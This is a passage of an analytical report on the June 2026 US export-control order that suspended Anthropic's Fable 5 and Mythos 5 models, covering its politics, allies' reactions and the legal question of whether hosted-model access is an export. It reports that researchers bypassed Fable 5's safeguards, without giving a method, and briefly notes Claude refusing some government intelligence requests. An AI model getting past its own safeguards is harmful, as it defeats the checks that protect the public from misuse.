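The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government, and the panel delayed its effect, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Varona (2026) reports in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* that Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Leon Panetta, a former CIA director,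 supported the request. The government opposed it on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). The latest step in the public record came two days later, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

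Foreign governments could make the Pentagon's argument at least as strongly. The majority thought a customer could reasonably worry that its supplier might redesign a model so that it no longer did what the customer needed. A foreign ministry that uses a hosted model has the same worry about the developer, and a second one about the developer's government. The Pentagon could respond by excluding Claude and turning to other American developers, but most countries have no frontier developer of their own.

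### Use by US intelligence agencies

The court case also provides some evidence about intelligence work, which agencies rarely describe in public. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), the record includes cases in which Claude refused government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material that described violence, so someone in the government was trying to use the model on intelligence material. PJ Media is an opinion site, and its summary doesn't include the agencies' names or how often they made such requests. The record also mentions a disagreement over a sensitive military operation abroad, but that alone doesn't establish what Claude did in the operation.

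American officials have also benefited from the restricted models. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer cites press reports from 24 June that Mythos had found flaws in classified US government systems. The firm lists the US government among the model's first testers, while Anthropic's April announcement mentioned only discussions with officials. Either way, some of the government had access to Anthropic's models despite the Pentagon's designation.

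In August the NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). He did not identify the companies taking part in the new testing programme, in which the NSA has a key role. His statement shows what the agency wants, which is weaker evidence than a record of what it uses, but the June order gives the NSA a way to get at least some models before anyone else outside the developer.

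That early access creates a conflict of interest for the NSA. The agency would want to repair a flaw in software that American hospitals run, but it might prefer to keep quiet about one in software that mainly foreign governments use. The order requires suitable limits on how the government uses the models but doesn't specify them. It also has the NSA help form a clearinghouse that finds flaws and coordinates repairs. None of this shows that the agency would misuse what it learns, but a foreign government would still have good reason to want its own testers to see the same model at the same time.

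### The case for a list, and the case against

Early access helps defenders only if they repair software before attackers get a similar model. By early June, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Some might release them without adequate safeguards. If that forecast is roughly right, partners can use each month of restricted access to fix flaws that attackers could otherwise find easily.

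People who are not on the list benefit too. When OpenBSD's maintainers repaired the 27-year-old flaw, everyone who installed the update was safer. This is probably the best argument for starting with companies whose software millions of others use. The argument is weaker for software that one organisation wrote for its own use, such as a hospital's booking system, because no Glasswing partner has a reason to scan it.

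Anthropic acknowledged in June that checking, reporting and repairing software flaws, rather than finding them, had become the bottleneck. A joint report by three security organisations, cited by CyberScoop, concluded that defenders are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term. Each repair also creates a risk for users who are slow to update, because an attacker can compare the old and new code to work out what was wrong. A hospital in a poorer country that installs updates six months late may therefore be less safe for a while after a flaw is fixed than it was before.

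Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need the most advanced cybersecurity tools. Its June list had roughly 200 organisations, about 0.1% of the total even if only 200,000 need them. The organisations on the list were also already well placed, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products. Early access to Mythos Preview could help them improve those products before a rival abroad sees the model. A list drawn up for safety can therefore strengthen companies that were already ahead, even if nobody intended that. Opening applications to more security teams reduces this advantage, but the developer still decides who qualifies.

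Testing before release gives allies a partial remedy. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, worked with its American counterpart to test Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. A government can use such tests to learn what kinds of attack to expect and to warn hospitals and power companies before the model is widely available. Its experts can also use the results to judge a developer's claims independently. But the tests don't let British companies use the model to scan their own software, and the testing depends on continued permission. If the unpublished American framework does restrict sharing with foreign governments, even a close ally could lose early access to the models its companies will later have to defend against.

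## The June 2026 order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

Britain's AI Security Institute helped test the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Three days later all users, including those in Britain, lost access because the US Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic not to supply the model to foreigners without a licence. The controls lasted 18 days. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes them as the US government's first explicit limit on the release of a frontier model.

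### The launch and the weeks before it

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the same day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model, and only a small number of Project Glasswing partners received Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Anyone who got past all of Fable 5's safeguards would therefore have had much of what Mythos 5 can do, which helps explain why officials took a reported bypass so seriously.

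A single unnamed person close to Anthropic said the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Anthropic and the administration had already fallen out over who was getting Mythos. Officials had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that were to receive it, but the company later disclosed that about 50 more already had access, according to The Washington Post's *How Anthropic lost the White House’s trust*. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Anthropic quickly withdrew that company's access, and a person close to Anthropic denied that it had withheld the name. Other news accounts suggested that the company was SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China.

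Officials at the Defense Department, the CIA and the NSA wanted to use export controls at that point, weeks before anyone reported a bypass, but others in the administration thought that was too drastic. The 12 June order therefore probably had two causes, a technical report and an older suspicion that Anthropic was careless about its customers.

### From a reported bypass to a letter

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told Anthropic that they had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials about the finding, and then told the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

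Why he did so is unclear. Herrera and Nolan's sources at Amazon said the subject came up on a call arranged for another purpose, and that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, a Politico report (Cai and Haslett, 2026), cites a person who said Amazon was answering an official request for feedback. Neither account suggests that Amazon asked for export controls.

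Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other senior officials met on Friday morning. That afternoon, in three calls, they pressed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to withdraw the model voluntarily. He answered that the bypass was specific and much less dangerous than one that would remove all the safeguards, but the officials did not accept this.

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had taken both models offline by 10 pm.

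Lutnick told Anthropic to obtain a licence before supplying either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He threatened criminal and civil penalties, and wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. He relied on a power over emerging technologies. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before, and lawyers dispute whether it covers a hosted model.

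Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. That seems consistent with what Reuters saw, since Lutnick named a danger without giving the evidence for it.

### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

The letter's wording left Americans in the United States free to use both models, but Anthropic had no practical way to separate them from other users.

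Lutnick's order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, because export law treats releasing controlled technology to them as an export to their own country, a rule known as deemed export. A company can cut off most users in a foreign country by blocking that country's network addresses and payment cards. This would miss a French student in Chicago, who uses an American network and probably an American bank card, and the company can't tell her citizenship from her requests. Anthropic said that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time and that the order took effect immediately.

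Business accounts made selective compliance harder because an API key identifies a company, not a person, so a firm with 500 programmers looks like a single customer. Anthropic also sold Fable 5 through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. To comply selectively, Anthropic would have needed those platforms and thousands of employers to check their users' nationality within a few hours.

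Mistakes would have been likely, and dangerous because the government was threatening prosecution. If Anthropic had introduced an identity check that wrongly let through one in a thousand of 50 million foreign users, 50,000 people would have been using the models without a licence.

The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic needs engineers to keep its models running, watch for misuse and repair the filters, and it could not easily have moved all that work to American staff in one evening.

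Anthropic might have kept serving a few American organisations that could guarantee only Americans would use the model. Even that would have been awkward, because security companies depend on engineers and researchers who are not US citizens, as Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, pointed out in Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). The government seems to have recognised this problem, because when it later approved a list of organisations, it had to exempt their foreign employees too.

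### What stayed available

Anthropic's other models kept working, including Claude Opus 4.8, its strongest general model before Fable 5. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported this on the first night. Other developers' models, including GPT-5.5, were unaffected, and at least some early Glasswing partners kept access to Mythos Preview.

A program set to use Fable 5 would have failed until someone switched it to another model in its settings. This was a small fix for most customers, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and few could have built much that worked only with it. An order against a model that companies had relied on for a year would have done far more damage.

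### How the models came back

Officials had asked Anthropic on Friday morning to send its technical experts to Washington. The experts joined meetings by video over the weekend and arrived on Sunday night, which some officials took as a sign that the company did not see the matter as an emergency. More talks followed at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June, but Herrera and Nolan reported that the talks had ended without agreement by Tuesday. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security researchers think no developer can build yet.

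By 18 June the two sides were working on a deal, including a shared way to judge how serious a bypass is. The first result came on 26 June, when Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees, or Anthropic's own foreign staff. The annex covered more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

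Everyone not on the list remained under the original controls, and Lutnick did not change the restrictions on Fable 5. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A listed hospital could therefore have lost Mythos 5 again without doing anything wrong. OpenAI was releasing its own model to a reviewed list of partners that week, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*.

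Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July, with a new filter against the reported bypass. The government had lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic announced that day that Fable 5 would be available the next day. It confirmed on 1 July that access was restored. Customers who bought the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had only a promise that access would follow as quickly as possible. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) instead gives 30 June as the date of Fable 5's return.

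The government also withdrew the Mythos 5 restriction in full. In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either model, according to The New York Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models*. Some reports suggest otherwise because many users still could not get Mythos 5. Anthropic had restored it to some American organisations and was still "coordinating" with the government about the other Glasswing partners, American and foreign. Foreign partners no longer faced a licence requirement, but they still had to wait for Anthropic and, apparently, for officials.

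Anthropic agreed to Lutnick's conditions, which were to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reconsider if the company broke those commitments or if circumstances changed. The second ground is very broad, so foreign customers regained access without any assurance of keeping it.

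### What the shutdown cost

The outage is well documented, but public accounts contain no count of the companies that lost business, the flaws that went unrepaired or the attacks that defenders would otherwise have stopped.

The most formal claim of harm came from Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that sued on 23 June over the order. According to Rasser, the company told the court that losing access was eroding its viability as a business. A plaintiff has reason to emphasize its losses, and Rasser gives no figures from the case.

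Other evidence from customers is anecdotal. Michael Semick, an entrepreneur in Seattle, had been using Fable 5 to help write software for his start-up and found it much better than the alternatives at some long reasoning tasks. He told The Washington Post that the shutdown would slow him down but not stop his business. Many programmers probably had a similar experience, since they could return to the model they had been using the week before, but one founder's account is not enough to establish this.

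The loss may have been more serious for cyber defenders, since Mythos 5 was better than its substitutes at their work. Gloster said the halt cut short a period in which companies were using Mythos to find flaws before attackers had similar tools. Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about eight weeks, and at that rate they would have found roughly 3,000 more during the 18-day halt. The actual loss was probably much smaller, since some partners kept Mythos Preview and repairs were already lagging behind discoveries.

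Axios wrote that the loss of the models had stunted allies' cyber capabilities, but gave no numbers or examples. The best-documented case is still ENISA's loss of access. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, said researchers had been studying the switched-off model, companies had been testing it and hospitals had been piloting it. He named none of them in the remarks Bracy quotes in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

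### A last resort or an ultimatum

A senior White House official told Politico that the export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". By this account, Anthropic could have avoided the order by withdrawing Fable 5 itself while the two sides examined the problem.

A person close to Anthropic rejected that version in *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). The person said that the White House gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, without any details of the actual threat, and that nobody begged or even asked for cooperation.

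Parts of both accounts fit the timeline. According to Anthropic's side, officials first asked for Amodei around noon and had him on the phone within 75 minutes. Lutnick's letter came about four hours after that. Officials could have spent much of the afternoon pressing him and still have set a 90-minute deadline near the end. The two sides still dispute whether officials were offering to work on the problem or only demanding a withdrawal.

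The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Officials had shown Amazon's findings to the NSA and believed they had proof of a serious problem. Anthropic called the bypass narrow and said no tester had found a universal one. It later reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could match what Fable 5 had produced in Amazon's report. Kimi K2.7 is a Chinese model, so if Anthropic's tests are right, Chinese military intelligence did not need Fable 5 for this ability.

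Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a great deal at stake, since it was preparing to list on the stock market and had recently been valued at $965 billion. But it has some support from officials involved. According to *The Anthropic episode* (Christakis, 2026), the New York Times reported that some of them later thought the document behind the alarm was misleading, because GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities.

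A defender of the order could answer that officials were more worried about the next bypass than about this one. Outsiders had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release, the model behind those safeguards was Mythos 5, and Anthropic expected someone to find a universal bypass eventually. This reasoning is sound, but it also applies to other developers' models, as Jassy had told Bessent. The administration restricted only Anthropic's models, so it is hard to rule out that the company's earlier quarrels with officials affected the decision.

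Anthropic had also spent months saying publicly how dangerous Mythos was. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, wrote that if a company describes its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word".

### The security experts' letter

On Sunday 14 June, a group of security experts published an open letter asking Lutnick and Cairncross to reverse the order. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised it. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) counted over 40 signatures that evening, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) counted nearly 150 by Tuesday. Reports that give 80 or 100 were written between those two counts.

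The signatories wrote that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", since security teams used several others for the same work every day. They also wrote that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones. In their view, an order that took the best tools from defenders while attackers kept similar ones would make everyone less safe. They asked for an open and scientific way of assessing such risks in future.

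Some of the signatories worked for companies that used Anthropic's models and wanted them back. But the list also included people from Google, a competitor, who had less to gain from defending Anthropic. The letter is good evidence that many experienced defenders thought the order was a mistake. It doesn't establish how serious the bypass was, because that depends on Amazon's report, whose contents were not public.

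Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the Biden administration's proposed bill of rights for AI, wanted independent testing and did not think developers' blog posts about their own tests were enough. His position did not fully match either side's.

### Macron's switch

The order came three days before the leaders of the Group of Seven (G7) met in Évian, France. At the meeting, President Emmanuel Macron forcefully urged the United States not to keep the most advanced AI to itself, Newsday (2026) reports. He warned that American AI companies could lose value if access to their models could be turned off like a light switch.

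Macron was appealing to the developers' commercial interest in keeping foreign customers. He also talked with the other leaders, and with Amodei and Altman, about supplying the strongest models abroad through trusted partners, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). Nothing in the public record shows that this pressure ended the controls. In his letters, Lutnick credited Anthropic's work with the US government, and the published passages do not mention allies.

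Philippe Latombe, a French MP who has fought data transfers to the United States in court, was blunter and called the order a clear case of a "kill switch". French leaders from the far right to the far left agreed that the country had become too dependent. *Dependence Day?* (2026), a note from the French AI and Digital Council, an official advisory body, described the order as a further step towards making cut-offs of foreign services normal.

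### Christakis's reply

Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, thinks the Europeans misread what had happened. He accepts that they depend on American models and that one government's decision was enough to remove them, but he disputes that Washington was targeting Europe.

He starts from the officials' first request, which was reportedly that Anthropic withdraw the model for everyone, including Americans. When Amodei did not agree, the officials needed a legal power that worked immediately. Export control was available, and it applies to foreigners. He finds no equally quick power to stop Americans from using an American model at home. The distinction between Americans and foreigners would then have come from the legal tool and not from any policy towards allies. The outcome also fits this reading, since the models went offline in the United States as well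 as abroad.

Christakis nonetheless objects that nationality is a poor guide to who is dangerous. The order barred a French or British defender protecting a power grid but did nothing about an American criminal. He also criticises the secrecy, the short deadline and the failure to give allies any notice.

Christakis's argument about motive is persuasive for 12 June, although it relies on what unnamed officials told Politico about their own intentions. It fits the letter of 26 June less well. For four days, a list of American institutions could legally use Mythos 5 while allied governments and foreign companies still needed a licence. On Christakis's reading, the June order was not meant to divide Americans from everyone else in this way. Officials may simply have started with the organisations they knew best. Whatever the reason, a European hospital would have been in the same position, and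 for planning it should probably care more about how fast it can lose access than about whether anyone intended that.

### Rasser's case for smaller remedies

Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, argues that the government took such a drastic measure because it had no milder option. He wants Congress to create an agency that reviews frontier models and can impose remedies proportionate to what it finds.

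| What the review finds | Rasser's remedy |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A repair, with monitoring |
| Moderate help to people who misuse the model | Release on conditions, narrower access, more logging |
| A dangerous ability behind safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access, compulsory repairs |
| An acute threat to national security | Emergency order, classified review, escalation across government |

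The bypass would fall in the first row by Anthropic's account, and in the third or fourth by the officials' account. A scale of remedies would not have settled the argument in June, because somebody would still have had to choose the row, so Rasser's proposal depends on a reviewer that both sides trust. The obvious candidate, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has roughly 30 staff. By his figures, it has received about $30 million since 2024 and spends about a tenth as much as its British counterpart. The commerce secretary, who signed the June order, can dismiss the center's head at any time.

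For urgent cases, Rasser proposes a 72-hour review, then a temporary order, and a written decision within 30 days. He argues that three days is enough because the agency would only be checking one specific claim against tests it had already run before release.

If such a review had begun when Lutnick's letter arrived, it would have ended on the evening of Monday 15 June. Customers would have kept Fable 5 while Anthropic repaired the filter if the review had confirmed the company's account. If it had confirmed the officials' account instead, a temporary restriction could have lasted until the written decision, which might have come as late as mid-July, about two weeks after the real controls ended. So the proposal would not necessarily have brought the models back sooner. Its main advantages are that the government would have had to prove its case to someone independent and give its reasons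 in writing, and that the restriction would have lapsed if the government missed the deadline.

Rasser also wants the United States and its allies to recognise one another's security evaluations. This would give a British or Japanese evaluator a recognised role before a model's release, though their governments would gain no vote on an American emergency order.

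## Whether using a hosted model counts as an export

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's June order depended on the legal claim, untested in court, that a developer exports its model when someone in Berlin sends a prompt to it in an American data centre and gets an answer. If that is right, the government can cut off the foreign users of any American model by writing to its developer. Otherwise, it needs a new law, a different legal power or the developer's cooperation.

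### How export controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations cover goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information someone needs to develop, produce or use a controlled item. They can therefore cover the plans for an advanced chip as well as the chip itself.

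Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, who will receive it and what they will do with it. BIS keeps a list of sensitive items, each with a classification number, and exporters need a licence to send a listed item to some or most countries. They can usually send unlisted items without a licence, unless the recipient or the use is forbidden.

The regulations apply to four kinds of transfer. A company exports an item by sending it out of the United States, and reexports it by sending it from one foreign country to another. Handing it to someone else within a foreign country is an in-country transfer. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a deemed export. Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that Lutnick applied his licence requirement to all four. The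 order was lawful only if the model was an item the regulations cover and giving someone access to it was one of these transfers.

### The letter and the two provisions it cited

Lutnick used an is-informed letter, in which BIS tells one company that it now needs a licence for a stated kind of transaction. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation, and BIS normally keeps it private. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department has fairly often used these letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, sometimes as a first step towards a public rule. The letter to Anthropic was much broader, because it covered every foreign person.

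An is-informed letter can tell a company that a power applies to it, but it can't create the power. Lutnick cited two.

Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence for any item they cover if there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, will get it. BIS doesn't have to list the item first. In an article on Mondaq, the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for finding such a risk. But it calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented, since the provision concerns specific countries.

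The government's best answer is probably that access can be diverted. A Chinese officer can use a French account, and resellers had already used thousands of false accounts to get around Anthropic's own ban on China. That risk makes a rule covering more than China easier to defend, but it falls far short of justifying a ban on a Canadian lawyer's software team.

The other provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It suits a worldwide control better because it isn't tied to military intelligence, but it comes with an interagency and public notice process, set out in the next part of the same law. On 18 June, four members of Congress asked Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) whether he had followed that process before treating the models as an emerging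 technology.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, gave a partial answer at a House hearing in July. He said there had been no interagency review and none was required, because is-informed letters don't go through the process BIS uses for licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). This answer is reasonable for section 744.22 but less convincing for section 4817, because the members had asked how the department identifies an emerging technology, not how it sends letters.

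Neither provision specifies how dangerous a model has to be. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, describes two possible tests. Under one, the government asks whether a model adds to what an adversary can already do with other models. Anthropic made this kind of argument in its defence in June, when it claimed that rival models could match what Fable 5 had produced. Under the other test, a sensitive ability is enough by itself, and nearly every frontier model has one. Hoefer's best argument for this broader test is that a government can't take back an ability once it has spread. The argument is strong for weights but weaker for hosted access, which the provider can withdraw, although users keep any attack code they have already received.

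### The case that access is not an export

The main argument against treating the use of a hosted model as an export is that the user sends text and gets text back, while the weights, architecture and source code stay with the provider. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay from the Harvard Law Review, concludes that calling this exchange a release of the model's technology is "a considerable stretch". In *Why Commerce’s Anthropic export letter may be legally flawed*, Phillips-Robins (2026) also makes the absence of any export his first objection.

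BIS's record is the strongest support for this view. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated the use of cloud software as outside export controls as long as the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown says that companies have relied widely on these opinions and that BIS still has them on its website. BIS can change its position, and all three opinions predate chatbots that can write attack code. But a court would probably expect BIS to explain the change publicly, which an unexplained private letter would not do.

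BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. This helps Anthropic with the weights, since an ordinary user cannot read them. It helps much less with the model's answers, which the user does read.

Another argument draws on how the regulations treat ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which machines run and people can barely follow. The deemed-export rule covers source code but not object code. An employer in California can therefore give a foreign engineer a complete copy of a controlled program in object code without making a deemed export, and a person who only sends prompts to a hosted model receives far less than that.

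The object-code argument is strong for people inside the United States. It doesn't cover customers abroad, because sending controlled object code to Berlin is an ordinary export of software. It could also exempt more than its supporters want. A model's weights somewhat resemble object code, since they are numbers that a machine runs and nobody can read. If a court accepted the comparison, even a foreign employee in California who copied the weights might not have received a deemed export. Most lawyers who have written about the order avoid this result by classifying weights as technology, as BIS did when it put them on its list in 2025.

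Critics of the order also point to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026. Rozenshtein (2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*) and Mayer Brown read the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought BIS lacked this power. This is the weakest of the arguments, because only one chamber had passed the bill and legislatures sometimes write a power into law just to end doubts about it.

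The Harvard Law Review essay also suggests that the regulations might not cover Fable at all, because they exempt software that is already widely available. That exemption seems to fit an open-weight model better than Fable, which Anthropic let the public use for three days but never published.

### The replies

The government's defenders can point out that export controls have long covered intangible items. Loveless makes this case as an export attorney in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, and adds that a frontier model is exactly the kind of civilian technology with military uses that the controls exist to govern. This is a good reason to treat a model as a controlled item, but it doesn't settle whether a person who uses the model has received it.

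If a rival can train its own model on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation, then enough access might amount to a transfer of Claude. Hoefer mentions a single-source report that officials were worried partly because a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. Anthropic says officials never raised this with the company.

Distillation, however, requires a great many answers and transfers only part of a model's ability. A customer who asks for help with twenty invoices obtains nothing that a rival could use. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that engineers can reconstruct source code from object code, with a lot of work, and that BIS has never treated this as a reason to apply the deemed-export rule to object code. Distillation might therefore justify controlling the bulk collection of answers, but it is a weak reason to require a licence for each foreign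 account.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, raises a more promising theory, that some answers may themselves be controlled technology. The regulations already cover certain equipment and software for cyberattacks. If a model gives someone the information needed to develop such a tool, the answer might count as technology, and sending it to Berlin would be an export even though the weights never moved. An American engineer who emailed the same information could also need a licence, so the theory would not create a special rule for AI.

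The Harvard Law Review essay raises two objections to this. The first is that Lutnick restricted the models rather than any class of answers, and never identified the controlled items that the answers would help someone build. Mayer Brown makes a similar objection, which is serious because information counts as technology only in relation to a controlled item. The second is that a foreign user has only potential access to answers the model hasn't written yet. This seems much weaker, because any licence requirement concerns transfers that haven't happened yet, and the user does receive the answer once the model writes it.

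Even if some answers are exports, most are not, and Lutnick blocked all of them. Rozenshtein thinks Lutnick would have to defend the total ban as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers, a point the two sides disputed. Under the rules as they stood in June, the better view is that access alone doesn't export a model, though particular answers might be exports in their own right. That possibility could support an order about certain answers, or a demand for better filters, but it would be a weak basis for the total ban.

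He could have tried sanctions law instead of export controls. The Treasury already bars Americans from providing certain cloud-based services to Russia, so it doesn't need to call a service an export. But the main sanctions statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, protects trade in "informational materials", and a model's answers may qualify. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, sanctions are an even weaker basis than export controls for an order covering all foreigners. They would probably work better against a single hostile country.

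### Three people and one model

Suppose an Anthropic engineer has a copy of the weights on a machine in London. Anthropic exported the weights when it sent them, even if she is American, because they left the United States. In mid-June 2026, Lutnick's letter would have required a licence for that export. By December, Anthropic probably would not have needed one, because Lutnick had withdrawn the letter and BIS had taken weights off its list.

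The government would have a harder time treating API use by an Indian engineer in California as an export. The deemed-export rule can apply to her as a foreign person, unless she has become a citizen or permanent resident. But the rule requires a release of technology or source code, and under BIS's past approach she has received neither. That could change if she worked for Anthropic and her job let her read the weights, or if the model gave her an answer that was itself controlled technology.

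The deemed-export rule covers releases to foreign nationals inside the United States, so it does not apply to the customer in Berlin. The model's answers leave the United States when she uses it, but the model does not. A summary of her invoices is not controlled technology, but working instructions for a controlled hacking tool might be, in which case the provider would have exported those instructions.

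If a provider serves a European customer from a data centre in Frankfurt, it must have a copy of the weights in Germany, and almost anyone would count sending them there as an export. The US government could require a licence for each new model the provider wanted to install there, without having to argue that remote access is itself an export. Insisting on a European data centre may therefore protect the customer's data better, but it may also give the US government a firmer legal basis for cutting her off.

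### Legion LegalTech v. United States

One of Anthropic's customers tried to get a court to decide the question. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June 2026. Anthropic was not a party to the suit. Some of Legion's developers are Canadians working in Canada. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reports that Legion asked the judge to set the order aside and planned to seek a temporary block on its enforcement.

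Legion claimed that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, the sanctions statute and the Administrative Procedure Act (the general law on how agencies make decisions), according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It argued that giving someone access to a model is not a release of it, and that Fable counts as informational material. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, also asked what would stop the government from doing the same to OpenAI, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

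The case ended without a ruling. Sawicki (2026), in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims, days after the government withdrew the order. Legion had sued 11 days into an 18-day restriction, which left the court a week to rule before the restriction ended. The next challenge could easily end without a ruling too. A developer would usually rather negotiate than sue the agency that decides when its models can return, and once the models are back, a customer has little left to ask a court for.

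The Commerce Department did not concede anything either. When Lutnick exempted certain organisations on 26 June, he still described their access in terms of exports and deemed exports, according to Semafor's extract from his letter. He used the same terms when he ended the requirement for both models on 30 June, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). At the July hearing, a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that developers had now seen that his agency has "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model if they ignore the voluntary process set up in June, according to S&P Global.

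### The AI Diffusion Rule

Before June 2026, the US government had tried only once to put frontier models under export control, and that attempt covered model weights. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, sorted countries into tiers, and added the weights of some advanced models to the control list under the number 4E091.

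The new number covered closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they were trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. Developers did not need a licence under this control for models below that threshold or models with published weights. According to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, BIS also extended its authority to certain weights produced abroad.

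The rule would have covered the London engineer's copy of a large closed model, but not the Berlin customer's prompts. It is a useful comparison with the June letter because it is the most ambitious AI export rule so far. The administration that wrote it controlled the model file and did not claim that people receive a model by using it.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026, though some later accounts, including Rozenshtein's and the Harvard Law Review's, treat the announcement as the end of it. The control on weights was therefore still in the regulations on 12 June 2026, but unenforced. Lutnick could hardly have relied on it, since his own department had disowned it and it would not have covered most users.

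### The November 2026 rule

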